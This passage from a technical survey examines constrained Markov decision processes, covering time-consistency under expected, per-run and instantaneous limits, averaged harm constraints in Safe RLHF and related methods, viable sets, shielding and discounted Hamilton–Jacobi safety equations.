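| Chain 2 | action $a$ in $y$ | 10 | 0.05 |
| Chain 3 | action $b$ in $y$ | 20 | 0.1 |

These numbers come from *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011), except for the 0.05, which comes from a restatement of the example in *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (Misra, Wisniewski and Kallesøe, 2023).

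Starting from $x$, action $a$ gives an expected share of $0.5 \cdot 0.2 + 0.5 \cdot 0.05 = 0.125$, which just meets the limit. Action $b$ gives $0.5 \cdot 0.2 + 0.5 \cdot 0.1 = 0.15$. Choosing $b$ with even a small probability would exceed the limit, so the only feasible policy is to always choose $a$. But if the process started in $y$, $b$ would meet the limit with a share of 0.1 and earn twice as much as $a$.

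Haviv's argument, as Chong and colleagues present it, has the following steps:

1. A plan that is optimal at the start should remain optimal in every state it leads to, as Bellman's principle requires.
2. A decision should not depend on outcomes that can no longer happen. Chong and colleagues take this premise from Shapiro, who uses it as the definition of time consistency.
3. A limit on an expected frequency violates both requirements. The plan chooses $a$ in $y$, where $b$ would be better under the same limit, and the only reason is the unsafe states of chain 1, which the process can't enter from $y$.
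4. The fault therefore lies in the form of the limit.

The second premise supports the first, because if only outcomes that are still possible matter in $y$, then the best action there is the same whether the process started in $y$ or arrived from $x$. The arithmetic in step 3 is correct, so anyone who disputes the conclusion has to reject one of the two premises or offer a better limit.

### A limit that changes along the way

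Chong and colleagues question the first premise by asking whether the rest of the plan must be optimal for the same problem, or whether the limit may change to account for the other branches.

Let $q$ be the probability that the plan reaches state $y$ at a given step, and let $D$ be its expected share of unsafe steps if it is somewhere else at that step. In a long-run average the steps before $y$ don't count, so the plan meets a limit of $B$ if its share from $y$ onwards is at most

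$$B_y = \frac{B - (1-q)\,D}{q}.$$

This is the *residual limit* in $y$. In Haviv's example it is $(0.125 - 0.5 \cdot 0.2)/0.5 = 0.05$, which permits $a$ and excludes $b$. Chong and colleagues prove that an optimal plan remains optimal in each state it reaches if the residual limit replaces the original one. If another continuation from $y$ earned more within the residual limit, the planner could substitute it and get a better plan from the start.

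Their proof subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to a non-negative multiplier times the cost minus the limit. It requires the resulting long-run average to be the same in every chain that the plan reaches. Haviv's example doesn't satisfy this condition. Chain 1 earns nothing and exceeds the limit, so its average after the penalty is at most 0. Chain 2 earns 10 and stays below the limit, so its penalty is zero or negative and its average is at least 10. No non-negative multiplier can make the two averages equal. The conclusion is still correct in this case because the substitution argument doesn't need a multiplier.

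A more serious problem is that the planner needs $D$ to compute the residual limit. In Haviv's example, $D$ is known in advance because chain 1 contains no decisions. In the corridor example, the same formula gives a residual limit of 1 in Z and 0 in Y, and the best policy is optimal in each corridor under these limits. But each corridor's limit depends on the plan for the other. The planner can therefore use the theorem to confirm a finished plan, but not to find one by working backwards, unless it also searches over ways of dividing the budget.

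The residual limit can also become absurdly generous, as Chong and colleagues show with a second example. A person wins a lottery with a small probability $\varepsilon$. A winner chooses whether to squander the money, and a loser chooses whether to buy a yacht. The expected share of time spent broke must not exceed 0.3. A loser who buys the yacht is broke 40% of the time, so losers do without it, and their formula implies that they are then broke 20% of the time. The residual limit for a winner is

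$$\frac{0.3 - (1-\varepsilon) \cdot 0.2}{\varepsilon} = 0.2 + \frac{0.1}{\varepsilon}.$$

With a 1% chance of winning, the limit on how often the winner can be broke is 10.2, or 1,020% of the time. Nobody can be broke more than 100% of the time, so the limit no longer restricts the winner. Chong and colleagues conclude that squandering is optimal whenever the chance of winning is below 1/11. The winner is allowed to squander because winning was unlikely, regardless of whether they can afford it.

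An expected budget can also allow high risk in rare branches of a safety problem. Suppose a delivery vehicle has a budget of 0.001 expected collisions per trip and averages 0.0005 on trips in clear weather. If the other 1% of trips take place in fog, the remaining budget allows $(0.001 - 0.99 \cdot 0.0005)/0.01 = 0.0505$ expected collisions per foggy trip, about fifty times the original limit. A planner that maximises reward will use this higher limit if driving fast in fog earns enough reward.

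### Limiting every run, or only what the agent controls

Haviv's remedy is to drop the expectation and require that a run meet the limit with probability 1. Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, had already compared the two kinds of limit for long-run average costs. They found that the two are equivalent in certain classes of MDP, but that the feasible and optimal policies differ in many others.

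When the limit applies to every run, a policy is feasible at the start if and only if it is feasible in every state it can reach. Other branches no longer affect whether the policy is feasible in a given state, so the lottery winner may not squander money. Chong and colleagues add a variant in which winners and losers both choose whether to buy a yacht. Only the winners may buy one, because only they can afford it, which agrees with common sense.

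The remedy leaves Haviv's original example with no feasible policy. Half of all runs enter chain 1, where the share of unsafe steps is 0.2, and no action can prevent this. Haviv noted the problem but didn't resolve it. The corridor example does have a feasible policy, but it has to go slowly everywhere, which reduces the reward from 1.5 to 0.

Chong and colleagues therefore suggest constraining only what the agent's decisions can affect. They replace the single limit with a separate expected limit in each chain, and omit chain 1 because the agent in $y$ cannot influence whether the process enters it. Action $b$ then has a share of 0.1, within its limit of 0.125, and is the best choice whether the process starts in $x$ or in $y$.

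This restores consistency but weakens the guarantee. From $x$, the expected share of unsafe steps is now 0.15, which the original limit ruled out. A designer who wants to keep the total at 0.125 has to subtract the uncontrollable part first, which brings back the residual limit of 0.05. The suggestion doesn't help with the corridors. The robot makes a decision in both, so a separate limit in each leads to the half-and-half policy with its reward of 1.

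Misra and colleagues reject the changing limit because they think safety guarantees should not depend on previous outcomes. They treat the problem as a zero-sum game between the agent and an opponent who sets a separate penalty for unsafe outcomes in each state. If a policy violates the limit in some state, the opponent can raise the penalty there without bound, so the agent has to respect the limit in every state. Their version minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward. Action $a$ has a cost of 20 and action $b$ a cost of 10, and the figures for the chains become probabilities of hitting an unsafe set.

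In $y$, the game compares

$$20 + \lambda\,(0.05 - 0.125) \quad\text{with}\quad 10 + \lambda\,(0.1 - 0.125),$$

where $\lambda \ge 0$ is the opponent's price. Both brackets are negative, so a positive price would only help the agent. The opponent sets $\lambda = 0$, and the agent chooses $b$. Misra and colleagues then work back to $x$, find that $b$ is optimal there too, and conclude that Bellman's principle holds after all.

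In the step back to $x$, the paper's penalty compares the limit of 0.125 with the contribution of chain 1 alone, $0.5 \cdot 0.2 = 0.1$. This omits the $0.5 \cdot 0.1 = 0.05$ that choosing $b$ adds, which brings the total to 0.15, the figure given earlier in the paper. Because this total exceeds the limit, the opponent could raise the penalty at $x$ without bound, so $b$ can't be a solution of the game as the paper defines it. Only $a$ respects the limit in both states, but it is still worse than $b$ in $y$, so the game doesn't remove the conflict.

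### When the average is the right thing to limit

Haviv's second premise is less convincing when many agents follow the same plan. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 vehicles, each of which goes through Haviv's process, and wants an average of at most 125 to be in unsafe states at any time. About 500 vehicles enter chain 1, where an average of 100 are in unsafe states. The other 500 reach $y$, where they add 25 to the average if they choose $a$ and 50 if they choose $b$. Choosing $b$ would therefore bring the total to 150, above the limit. A vehicle in $y$ can no longer enter chain 1, but the operator has good reason to take into account the 500 vehicles already there.

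The corridors make an even clearer case for averaging. If 1,000 robots each make one trip, the best policy and the half-and-half policy both lead to about 500 close passes, but the best policy earns 1,500 and the half-and-half policy earns 1,000. An operator who cares about total harm gains nothing from the separate limits. The people in corridor Z might object to averaging, because the best policy exposes them to all of the close passes and the average does not show who bears the risk.

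The same reasoning applies to a single robot that repeats the task every day, with a limit on its long-run average cost. The best policy is again to take the short cut only in Z, but this policy is now time-consistent, because one day's cost has no effect on a long-run average and the robot will meet both corridors again wherever it is today. According to Misra and colleagues, much of the work on reinforcement learning for constrained MDPs assumes a process of this kind, in which Haviv's counterexample doesn't arise.

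Even so, the planner can't enforce the budget separately in each corridor, because the long-run average is still $\tfrac12 y + \tfrac12 z$ and the correct limit in Y is still $1 - z$. An average budget can therefore be reasonable, and a plan for it can be time-consistent, even though the actions allowed in one state depend on the choices made in another.

### Limits on where the agent may be

Some limits apply to the probability of being in a certain state at a certain time. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe (2015), in *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints*, give the example of autonomous vehicles that search a disaster area for survivors and may not visit certain regions too often. If the vector $\mathbf{p}_t$ contains the probability of each state at step $t$, the limit is

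$$B\,\mathbf{p}_t \le \mathbf{d} \quad \text{at every step } t,$$

where the matrix $B$ and the vector $\mathbf{d}$ describe the safety requirements. In the simplest case $B$ is the identity matrix, and each state has its own maximum probability.

A limit that concerns one state and one step looks local, but it isn't. Suppose half of the vehicles are in region 1 and half in region 2, and at most 30% of all vehicles may be in region 3 at the next step. If a fraction $u$ of the vehicles in region 1 and a fraction $v$ of those in region 2 move to region 3, the limit is

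$$0.5\,u + 0.5\,v \le 0.3.$$

As in the corridor problem, but with a different budget, vehicles in region 1 may move with probability 0.6 if none in region 2 move, but only 0.1 if half of them do.

El Chamie and Açıkmeşe point out that ordinary backward induction can't find the optimal policy here because it relies on choosing the action in each state independently. Even finding a feasible policy can be hard, because the state distribution at a later step depends on products of the decisions at all earlier steps. They use no discounting, but they note that their results also apply to discounted problems after suitable rescaling.

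Backward induction works again if the planner treats the whole distribution as the state. Let $Q$ contain the probabilities of all actions in all states, let $M_t(Q)$ be the resulting matrix of transition probabilities, and let $\mathbf{r}_t(Q)$ be the vector of expected rewards. The best total reward from a distribution $\mathbf{p}$ is then

$$J_t(\mathbf{p}) = \max_{Q} \big[\, \mathbf{p}^{\top} \mathbf{r}_t(Q) + J_{t+1}\big(M_t(Q)\,\mathbf{p}\big) \big],$$

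where the maximum is over the decisions that keep the next distribution within the limit. Without the limit, $J_t(\mathbf{p})$ is just the average of the ordinary state values, and the maximisation splits into a separate problem for each state. With the limit it doesn't split, and the planner has to solve the equation for a continuum of distributions.

To get a practical algorithm, El Chamie and Açıkmeşe consider only decisions that would respect the limit from every permitted distribution. In the example, if regions 1 and 2 have no limits of their own, all the vehicles might be in either one, so at most 30% of the vehicles in each may move to region 3. The resulting policy is certain to be feasible and has a guaranteed minimum reward. But the restriction rules out sending 60% of the vehicles from region 1 and none from region 2, even when the vehicles are evenly divided and this would be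 the best plan.

### Harm averaged over prompts

Language models are a large-scale version of the two corridors. A user's prompt arrives by chance, like the corridor, and the model chooses a response after seeing it. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains the model to give responses that people prefer. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates preferences about helpfulness from preferences about harm. It trains one model to score how helpful a response is, which serves as the reward, and another to score how harmful it is, which serves as the cost. The cost is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones.

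Dai and colleagues first state the goal as a cost of at most 0 for every response to every prompt. They replace this with a limit on the average cost over prompts and responses because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee safety for all possible responses. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the same reason for the common use of averages. The choice therefore mainly reflects what training can achieve, not a judgement that total harm is what matters.

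To meet the averaged limit, Dai and colleagues subtract a weighted cost from the reward and adjust the weight during training. They applied three rounds of this method to Alpaca-7B, a small language model. On their evaluation prompts, the share of responses that human annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the averaged limit, because each round also involved new preference data, and from the second round on the researchers added prompts that had provoked harmful answers.

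In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) object that safe answers can offset unsafe ones, an effect they call "safety compensation". In their example, a model answers two prompts with costs of −10 and 5. The average cost is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0 even though the second answer is unsafe.

Negative scores make this problem worse for a language model than for the robot in the corridors. The robot can avoid close passes in one corridor to make room for them in the other, but unlike the language model, it can't earn credit by being exceptionally safe. The fleet operator's argument doesn't justify such credit, since a very harmless answer to one user doesn't undo the harm of an answer to another. If the score averages −6.92 over 99% of the prompts, the residual limit for the remaining 1% is $0.99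 \cdot 6.92 / 0.01 \approx 685$, which hardly restricts the answers to them.

Peng and colleagues replace each cost $C$ by its positive part, $\max(C, 0)$, before averaging. The two answers in the example then count as 0 and 5, and average 2.5. No answer can count as less than 0, so the average is 0 only if the model gives unsafe answers with probability 0. Their training algorithm, RePO, sorts each batch of answers into safe and unsafe. For safe answers, it improves only helpfulness. For unsafe answers, it also penalises the cost, with a weight that grows while violations occur, up to a fixed maximum.

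The experiments compare RePO with Safe RLHF on two small models. The average cost and the first safety rate below come from Dai and colleagues' cost model. The second safety rate comes from GPT-4's judgements on a different set of prompts.

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe answers (cost model) | Safe answers (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
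| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

After Safe RLHF, Llama3.2-3B has an average cost far below the limit of 0, yet nearly a quarter of its answers are unsafe by the same cost model. RePO reduces this share to under 9% and slightly raises helpfulness. It also lowers the average cost considerably, so it doesn't only redistribute the same harm. Peng and colleagues tested the offsetting effect more directly in another experiment, starting from a model whose average cost was already below the limit although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with the averaged limit did not improve safety further, while training with positive parts reduced the number of unsafe answers.

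RePO doesn't guarantee that every answer stays within the limit either, and some of its answers are still unsafe. Because the penalty weight has a maximum, an unsafe answer that is helpful enough can still gain more reward than it loses to the penalty.

Later work mostly still constrains some form of average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee that, with high probability, the trained model meets the limit on average cost. The guarantee addresses the risk that a finite sample of prompts gives a misleading estimate, but a model with costs of −10 and 5 would still pass.

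Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, defend limiting the average cost. They argue that a limit on each answer would require controlling the worst case over all possible responses, which makes training brittle. Like Peng and colleagues, they use a positive part, but they take it after averaging, so the penalty is proportional to $\max(\mathbb{E}[C] - d,\, 0)$, where $d$ is the limit. Unsafe answers therefore incur no penalty as long as the average cost is within the limit. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, where they call guarantees for each answer essential against *jailbreaks*, prompts that users design to get round a model's safety training.

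Their cost model weakens the offsetting effect by scoring every answer between 0 and 1, so a safe answer can offset only a limited amount of harm. With a limit of 0.1 on the average score, for example, at most 10% of the answers can score 1, however safe the others are. The limit therefore restricts how often the model can give clearly harmful answers, but all of those answers can still be to the same kind of prompt. Human evaluators preferred the resulting model to existing baselines about 60% of the time for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

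*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still uses the averaged limit. It states the problem as Safe RLHF does, but balances helpfulness against harm while the model generates its answer, without changing the trained model.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. Ideally, the new model should be no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given cost level. Such a model could not offset a few very harmful answers with many very harmless ones. The paper reports better harmlessness than Safe RLHF, including on a separate set of harmful requests, and competitive helpfulness.

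For training, however, Chittepu and colleagues relax this condition. They sort each model's costs from lowest to highest and compare them in order. They then add up the gaps where the new model's cost is lower, count the other gaps as zero, and require the sum to reach a certain size. If the reference model has costs of −1 and 5 with equal probability and the new model has −10 and 8, the measured improvement is $0.5 \cdot 9 = 4.5$, even though the cost of the more harmful answer has risen from 5 to 8. The paper also offers a version that can give the highest costs more weight.

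Even the strict comparison pools the costs of all prompts. In the corridor example, taking the short cut only in Y and taking it only in Z give the same distribution of costs, with 0 in half of the runs and 1 in the other half. A limit on the pooled distribution can't distinguish these policies, so it can't determine what the robot may do in either corridor.

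## Constraints that can be enforced in every state

Suppose the robot in the two corridors has to obey an instantaneous constraint, under which no single step may have a cost above 0.5. The short cut has a cost of 1, so it is ruled out in each corridor regardless of what the robot does in the other. The planner can therefore delete the short cut from each corridor's list of actions separately, which it could not do under an expected budget.

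A rule against entering unsafe states works the same way. It is an instantaneous constraint whose cost is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, with a limit of 0. Wachi and colleagues mention planetary exploration and medical treatment as applications where researchers want such limits to hold even while the agent is learning.

Under either constraint, a policy is feasible from a state exactly when its action there stays within the limit and the policy is feasible from every state to which that action may lead. This holds because each run is one step followed by a run from some next state, and the limit must hold on every run. As with Haviv's limit on every run, feasibility from a state doesn't depend on what happens in other branches. It doesn't depend on the past either, because staying well below the limit at one step doesn't raise the limit for a later one.

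### Building the viable set

It isn't enough to forbid the actions that cause harm immediately. A cart that is heading for a wall may be going too fast to stop, although it hasn't hit anything yet. The planner can find such states in advance:

1. Remove every unsafe state, and delete every action that itself costs more than the limit.
2. Remove every remaining state in which each remaining action may lead to a removed state.
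3. Repeat step 2 until nothing changes.

With finitely many states, the procedure must stop, because every round except the last removes at least one state. The states that remain form the *viable set*. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo et al., 2021) defines this set for continuous systems as the states from which a controller can keep the system away from failure indefinitely.

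For example, let the state of the cart be its distance $d$ from the wall in metres and its speed $v$ in metres per step, which is at most 4. In each step the cart raises its speed by 1, keeps it or lowers it by 1, and then moves forward at the new speed. It crashes if the new speed would take it further than $d$. The table gives the round in which the planner removes each state, with a dash for states it never removes.

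| Speed | $d=0$ | $d=1$ | $d=2$ | $d=3$ | $d=4$ | $d=5$ | $d=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | – | – | – | – |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | – |

A cart with speed 3 and 2 metres to go can brake to speed 2 and reach the wall without crashing. It then crashes on the next step even if it brakes again, because it has to move another metre. The planner removes the state at the wall with speed 2 in round 1, and the state with speed 3 and 2 metres to go in round 2. It removes the state with speed 4 and 5 metres to go in round 3, because that state is one step further from the crash.

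The planner removes 10 of the 35 states in total. In every remaining state with speed $v$, the cart has at least $v(v-1)/2$ metres left. This is the braking distance, because a cart that brakes as hard as possible moves $v-1$ metres, then $v-2$, and so on.

### Maximising reward over the surviving actions

In each surviving state, the planner keeps the actions that are certain to lead to other surviving states. An agent that uses only these actions never violates the limit.

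The restriction also excludes no policy that respects the limit. Suppose a policy, possibly one with memory or randomisation, sometimes takes an action that did not survive. That action either violates the limit itself or leads, with positive probability, to a removed state. If the planner removed that state in round $k$, every action there may lead to a state removed in an earlier round, so harm can follow within $k$ steps whatever the agent does, and the policy violates the constraint. The policies that respect the limit are therefore exactly those that use only the surviving actions, and ordinary dynamic programming finds the best of them, whether or not rewards are discounted.

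Suppose the cart starts 6 metres from the wall at speed 0 and should reach it as quickly as possible. Speeds of 1, 2 and 3 would take three steps, but the cart would arrive too fast to stop. After the first two steps, it has speed 2 and 3 metres to go. Accelerating from there leads to a removed state, keeping the same speed leaves one more step after that, and braking leaves two. The best plan therefore uses speeds of 1, 2, 2 and 1 and takes four steps. This plan is time-consistent because the limit is the same in every state and the agent's choices don't have to compensate for what happens in other branches.

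If the run has a last step and nothing after it matters, the planner should do only as many rounds of removal as there are steps left. With one step left, the cart with speed 3 and 2 metres to go can brake and end its run at the wall. The allowed actions therefore depend on the step as well as the state.

### Shielding

*Shielding* corrects an agent while it acts by replacing any deleted action the policy selects with one from the list of surviving actions. The list doesn't depend on the reward, so the same shield works for any policy, including an untrained one. For example, a cart that moves at speed 2 with 3 metres to go and picks its actions at random will accelerate a third of the time, after which it can't brake in time. A shield prevents this by replacing the acceleration with a surviving action.

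The usual methods for expected budgets offer no such protection during training. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, point out that these methods aim for a safe policy at the end and often violate constraints along the way. Their own method, ATACOM, removes the need for corrections by changing what the actions mean. For each constraint $k(s) \le 0$ it adds a variable $\mu \ge 0$ that measures the remaining room, so that

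$$k(s) + \mu = 0.$$

The policy then chooses only among directions of movement that preserve this equation. If $k(s)$ rises by 0.1, for example, $\mu$ has to fall by 0.1, and it can't fall below zero. Any action the policy samples is therefore safe, as long as the model of the robot's movement is correct.

Liu and colleagues tested ATACOM on a real robot arm that plays air hockey. The arm kept learning on the physical table, whereas real robots in earlier work with the method only ran policies trained elsewhere. The researchers take the constraint functions as given in their safety proof, so a designer whose constraints forbid only crashes still has to work out from which states the robot can avoid one.

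### The worst safety margin along a path

A robot with continuous positions and speeds has too many states to list. Control engineers instead use a *safety margin* $l(s)$, a number that is negative in unsafe states and otherwise measures how far the system is from them. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis* computes the largest margin that the agent can be sure to keep for the rest of the run:

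$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0}\, l(s_t).$$

The state is viable if $V(s)$ is at least zero. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the corresponding Bellman equation for a system without randomness, where $s'$ is the state to which action $a$ leads:

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{ l(s),\ \max_a V(s') \Big\}.$$

The smallest margin on a path occurs either now or later, and the agent can influence only the later part. For the cart, let the margin be the distance $d$, and let negative distances measure how far it would go past the wall. The best the cart can do for its safety is to brake as hard as possible, so

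$$V(d,v) = d - \frac{v(v-1)}{2}.$$

With speed 4 and 6 metres to go, the value is 0, and the cart can only just stop. With speed 3 and 2 metres to go, the value is −1. The formula also gives the allowed actions, which are those that lead to a state with $V(s') \ge 0$. The cart doesn't have to brake until only one such action is left.

A planner can solve the equation by starting from $V = l$ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. After $k$ rounds, $V$ is negative in exactly the states that $k$ rounds of the removal procedure eliminate. The starting point matters because the equation has other solutions. For example, if no margin is below −10, setting $V = -10$ in every state also solves it, but marks even a stationary cart as doomed. Iteration from $l$ finds the largest solution, which is the correct one, just as iteration from zero finds the least solution for a probability of harm.

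A learning algorithm usually starts from arbitrary estimates and makes errors, so it may not find the right solution. *Learning Safety Critics via a Non-Contractive Binary Bellman Operator* (2024) addresses this by using the fact that a state is either safe or not, although a discount is the more common remedy.

### The discounted safety equation

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, changed the equation to

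$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\, l(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{ l(s),\ \max_a V(s') \Big\}.$$

The first term is the present margin with weight $1-\gamma$, and the second is the old right-hand side with weight $\gamma$. Hsu and colleagues interpret $\gamma$ as the probability that the run continues. Only the present margin counts if the run ends now; otherwise, the worst of the present and future margins counts. As with a discounted cost, $\gamma$ makes the update a contraction, so the solution is unique.

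The discount makes dangerous states look safer. Suppose the brakes have failed and the cart rolls towards the wall at 1 metre per step from 20 metres away. It will certainly crash, and its margin then stays at −1, so the correct value is −1. The discounted values are very different:

| $\gamma$ | Discounted value | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12.0 | wrong |
| 0.99 | 1.2 | wrong |
| 0.999 | −0.8 | correct |

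The error is always in this direction, because the present margin is never smaller than the minimum that it partly replaces. A negative value at convergence therefore proves that a state is doomed, but a positive value doesn't guarantee that the state is viable, which is what a shield needs. Designers reduce the error by raising $\gamma$ towards 1 during training, which brings the discounted value closer to the true one.

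Hsu and colleagues add a target that the agent must reach without first entering an unsafe state. For every $\gamma$, their discounted equation accepts only states from which this is possible, because a run that ends before reaching the target counts as a failure. Without a target, a run that ends before the crash would count as safe. However, the designer has to supply the target, and the equation excludes states from which the agent could stay safe forever but could not safely reach it.

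El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, discount the margin itself. They work mainly with reaching a target in continuous time, but note that the same argument covers avoidance. In discrete steps, the equation for avoidance becomes

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{ l(s),\ \gamma \max_a V(s') \Big\}.$$

Multiplying a margin by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so a future crash still produces a negative value. For the cart without brakes, the value is $-\gamma^{21}$, or −0.81 with $\gamma = 0.99$. The update is again a contraction.

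Over an endless run, this version gives every viable state a value of 0. For example, a stationary cart 20 metres from the wall has discounted margins of 20, $20\gamma$, $20\gamma^2$ and so on, which approach 0. Doomed states still have negative values, but a learned approximation has to distinguish 0 from a negative number that may be tiny when the crash is far away. How the designer treats a value of exactly 0 also matters. El-Hajj and colleagues count a value of at most 0 as "reachable" in their version with a target. Over an endless run, that would include every state, but a strict inequality avoids this.

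### Learning the margin of a humanoid robot

In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the discounted approach to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. They first train a policy to walk at a given velocity, then learn the worst margin the robot will meet if it keeps following that policy. This value can therefore warn of a fall, but it doesn't show whether another policy could still prevent it.

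Fisac and colleagues' equation looks only one step ahead, so information about a fall travels back through the estimates one step per update. λ-Reachability addresses this practical drawback by looking ahead a random number of steps $n$ and recording the worst margin over those steps. The average of $n$ is $1/(1-\lambda)$, or 100 steps for the $\lambda = 0.99$ used in the main experiments. After those $n$ steps, the method includes its current estimate for the remaining future only with probability $\delta^n$.

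Chen and colleagues prove that the update is a contraction whenever $\delta$ is below 1, and that the learned value approaches the undiscounted one as $\lambda$ approaches 1, though some bias remains for $\lambda$ below 1. Separate parameters therefore control the method's stability and accuracy, whereas $\gamma$ controls both in the older equation. With $\delta = 0.99$, one of the settings they tried, the estimate of the future after 100 steps counts with probability 0.37. Ignoring the rest of the future can again only make a state look safer.

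The experiments cover walking on flat ground, walking on slopes and stairs, and avoiding moving obstacles. A random disturbance at the start of each episode pushes the robot towards danger. One measure of success is the share of the time before a failure that remains after the learned value first indicates danger. If the robot falls at step 100 and the first warning comes at step 40, this share is 0.6. Another is the error in the estimated margin.

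Chen and colleagues report significant improvements over one-step updates in separating safe states from unsafe ones and in estimating the margin. However, $\gamma$ in the one-step method rises only from 0.9 to 0.99. At 0.99 the cart without brakes still looked safe from 20 steps away, so part of the improvement may come from the one-step method's remaining discount rather than the longer look-ahead. The evaluation labels also rest on the assumption that a robot that is safe at the end of an episode stays safe afterwards.

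### Unknown dynamics and unbounded noise

To build the viable set, the planner needs a model of which states may follow each action. The model doesn't need exact probabilities, but it must include rare outcomes. If a wheel locks once in 10,000 steps on average, an agent that learns from 10,000 steps has a 37% chance of never encountering a lock. The agent would then keep actions that are safe only if the wheel doesn't lock. Liu and colleagues consider it almost impossible to find or correct an unsafe action without some prior knowledge.

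Known dynamics don't help much if the state has many dimensions. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit for methods that divide the state space into a grid at about 5 continuous variables. With 100 grid points per variable, that is 10 billion states. Fisac and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning to replace the grid with a neural network, and tested this on simulated robots with up to 18 state variables. They checked their results against analytic or numerical solutions where these existed.

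The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the networks need many samples and may lose earlier knowledge when training continues on new data, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Both problems make it hard to guarantee safety while the agent is still learning and has only a limited number of attempts.

When movement is random, the planner also has to use the minimum value over the possible next states to enforce a constraint on every run. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version of the discounted equation in which an opponent chooses the worst disturbance, but the equation still averages over the next states that remain possible. Suppose an action leads to a value of 5 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. The minimum is −1, but the average is 4.4, even though one run in ten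 ends in harm.

This strictness can leave the planner with very few actions. Suppose the cart's brakes can fail at any step, independently of the past. Then even a slow cart could reach the wall, because the brakes could fail at every step on the way. The planner therefore removes every state in which the cart is moving, and the only action left is to stand still.

If the noise is unbounded, even standing still may not be safe. Suppose a random push moves the cart in each step by a normally distributed distance with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. A cart standing 1 metre from the wall then hits it in the next step with a probability of about $10^{-23}$. This is negligible in practice, but the probability is greater than zero at every distance from the wall, so the first round of removal empties the viable set.

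A designer can respond by assuming a bound on the disturbance. Liu and colleagues prove that bounded disturbances cause only bounded violations under ATACOM. But this guarantee applies only while the disturbance stays within the assumed bound. If the designer ignores pushes of more than 0.5 metres towards the wall, the assumption has about a 3 in 10 million chance of failing at each step, and about a 25% chance of failing at least once in a million steps.

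### A limit on the probability of harm in every state

When the agent can't avoid all risk, a designer may want to limit the probability of harm in each state. Lee and colleagues look for a deterministic policy that takes the best safe action in every state. An action is safe if the undiscounted probability of ever reaching a hazard is at most $\theta$. If no action is safe, the policy should take the least dangerous one. They call this requirement *uniform optimality*.

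With $\theta = 0$, this gives the viable set again. With a positive limit, the planner must know what the policy will do later to decide which actions to allow. This is why the agent in Lee and colleagues' example kept switching between going left, towards the hazard, and going right.

Like the construction of the viable set, their remedy never restores a deleted action. The planner first computes each action's probability of harm within one step, which doesn't depend on later choices. It deletes the actions that exceed the limit, chooses the most rewarding of the rest, and uses this choice to estimate the probability of harm within two steps. It then repeats these steps for longer horizons. The estimates for going left in the example are as follows.

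| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of harm | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.878 |

At five steps, the estimate exceeds the limit of 0.85 and the planner permanently deletes the action. The agent then always goes right, with a hazard probability of 0.588. Because the lists of allowed actions can only shrink, they stop changing after a finite number of rounds.

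The result is safe but cautious. An agent that goes left on its first visit and right on every later one earns more and stays within the limit at the start, but the deletion rules this out. Such an agent would need to remember its first visit, and on its return it would have the same reason to go left, since the limit of 0.85 would again permit one such move.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on a small grid with a cliff, where the agent moves in its chosen direction half of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They compared it with ordinary value iteration, which recomputes the allowed actions from the latest estimates in each round. For a wide range of limits around 0.8, ordinary value iteration had not converged after 50 rounds, and it underestimated the probability of harm, so its policy appeared safe when it actually exceeded the limit. With permanent deletions and a horizon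 of 15 steps, the policy converged within 15 rounds and stayed within the limit.

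## Limits on every single run: adding the remaining budget to the state

Suppose a delivery robot may use at most 2 units of battery charge on each run. It first crosses a yard, which is dry or muddy with probability 1/2 each. Crossing uses no charge if the yard is dry and 2 units if it is muddy. The robot then reaches a junction, where it can climb a ramp, which uses 2 units and earns a reward of 10, or follow a level path, which uses no charge and earns a reward of 4.

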